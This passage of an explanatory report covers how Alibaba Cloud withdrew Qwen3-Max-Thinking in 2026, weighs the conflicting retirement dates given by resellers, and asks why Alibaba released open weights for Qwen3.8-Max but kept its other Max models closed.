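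During those three months, which start on the day of the announcement, new users cannot get access, and Alibaba may gradually lower the number of requests and tokens that existing customers can use per minute. Customers with higher limits than normal go back to the default first. A busy service could therefore run short of capacity weeks before the last day, when calls to the model start to fail.

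### When did Alibaba withdraw the model?

Alibaba stopped recommending Qwen3-Max-Thinking long before withdrawing it. Alibaba Cloud's *Models* (2026), dated 24 April, 88 days after the launch, lists the January snapshot among the models that are "legacy and no longer recommended". Alibaba instead recommended Qwen3.6-Max-Preview to customers who wanted its strongest reasoning.

Alibaba then announced two rounds of withdrawals for its Beijing and Singapore services, neither of which included Qwen3-Max:

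- Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models* set 13 May 2026 as the end for qwen-max-2025-01-25, an older closed model, and for a number of downloadable ones.
- Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* set 13 July for the undated name qwen-max, which is a different model from qwen3-max.

The dates for the Qwen3-Max family come from companies that resold it, and they disagree:

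| Name | End date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-max-thinking | 8 July 2026 | EmpirioLabs |
| qwen3-max | 8 September 2026 | EmpirioLabs |
| qwen3-max | 10 October 2026 | LLM Gateway |
| qwen3-max-preview | 10 October 2026 | EmpirioLabs |

10 October is the most credible date, because Alibaba Cloud also retired a batch of models that day. Its policy page links to six announcements for the batch but does not name the models. LLM Gateway gives that date for qwen3-max, which in February was the same model as the January snapshot. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Preview* gives the same date for the trial version.

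The reseller, EmpirioLabs, appears to have set the July and September dates itself. It could stop selling a model before Alibaba stopped running it. Alibaba Cloud lists no retirements in either month, and qwen3-max was still in an Alibaba price list from September or later. However, the retirement list may be incomplete, because it omits the withdrawals that Alibaba had announced for 13 July. Alibaba may instead have postponed them, as its policy allows.

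OpenRouter had a provider for Qwen3-Max-Thinking until 8 November, which fits badly with the 10 October date. OpenRouter may have been slow to remove a listing that no longer worked, or Alibaba may have given the model a few more weeks. Alibaba has also scheduled another batch for 19 January 2027. If the snapshot is in that batch, existing customers can still use it, and OpenRouter lost access early. But the matching dates from two resellers make October more likely. If October is right, the finished model was available for about eight and a half months.

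### What the withdrawal meant for customers

Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) was one customer that depended on the model. PolyU made it available on 1 March 2026, and less than eight weeks later Alibaba was telling customers not to use it for new projects. If Alibaba withdrew the model on 10 October, PolyU could have offered it for just over seven months.

In its withdrawal notices, Alibaba Cloud told customers to point their programs at the replacement model, adjust the settings and test everything thoroughly. The testing is usually the slow part. A prompt that made the old model return a table may get a paragraph from the new one, and a company that has checked a thousand answers for accuracy has to check them again. A researcher who published results from the January snapshot has a worse problem, because nobody can repeat the experiment once the snapshot is gone.

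In its May notice, Alibaba announced that it would stop running some downloadable models, including qwen2.5-72b-instruct and three small Qwen3 models. Because their weights were open, anyone with the files could keep using exactly the same model or pay another company to run it.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still stop running it. Google Cloud, for example, hosts open models from other developers but also retires them, and requests to a retired model fail. Because the weights are open, its customers can run the model elsewhere.

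### Did Alibaba open its later models?

Alibaba released the weights of one of its next four Max models:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Weights at release |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Downloadable within a week, text only |
| Qwen4-Max | November | Closed |

Alibaba kept the first two closed but continued to give away smaller models of the same generation. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* mentions Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

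Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model that people could download. Its API version accepts text, images and video, and up to a million tokens of input, but according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version handles only text and has a shorter context window.

The licence is also more restrictive than Apache 2.0. Besides the rule for large hosts, it requires a credit to the model in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A bank running the model for its own staff would probably have little trouble with these terms, but a large cloud company that wanted to undercut Alibaba would need Alibaba's permission first.

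DeepLearning.AI expected most developers to benefit indirectly, through lower prices from competing hosts and better privacy terms, since some hosts keep no customer data. The licence limits this somewhat, because the largest hosts are best placed to offer low prices. Running the model privately is even harder than running Qwen3-Max would have been. At one byte per weight, it needs thirty 80-gigabyte chips, while Qwen3-Max would have needed 13.

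For individuals, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B was the more useful release. It runs on a consumer machine, has all its features and uses the Apache 2.0 licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a score of 52 for Qwen3.8-27B and 58 for Qwen3.8-Max.

Alibaba also kept improving the version it hosted. On 2 September it added an upgraded snapshot, qwen3.8-max-0902, with better coding and image understanding, according to Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud didn't mention new weights in the log entry, so unless Alibaba published some separately, the downloadable model was out of date within weeks.

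### Why open one model and close the next?

Competition was probably a major reason for the August release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) described the two companies as part of a "tit-for-tat" contest in which a new model appeared every week. Moonshot released the weights of K3, which was the strongest open model yet. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after K3 became available. If Alibaba had kept its new model closed, developers who chose it over K3 would have given up open weights for a model that scored slightly lower on the Intelligence Index.

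However, Alibaba does not always open its best model when an open rival is ahead. In January 2026 it kept the weights of Qwen3-Max-Thinking closed, although Kimi K2.5 was seven points ahead. In November it also launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, although the model scored three points less than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

DeepLearning.AI seems to have been premature in calling the August release a "strategic shift" from Alibaba's habit of keeping its best models to itself. Alibaba offered Qwen4-Max as a preview to Token Plan subscribers on 11 November and as a normal API model on 16 November. It could still release the weights, but it has not repeated the quick release of August.

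Alibaba still gives away smaller models and protects its income from the largest. It can protect that income by withholding the weights, as it did in January and November, or by publishing them under a licence that restrains big competitors, as it did in August. One open release out of four is too little evidence to predict which it will choose next. A customer who needs to keep a model for years would be wise to choose one whose weights are already available.
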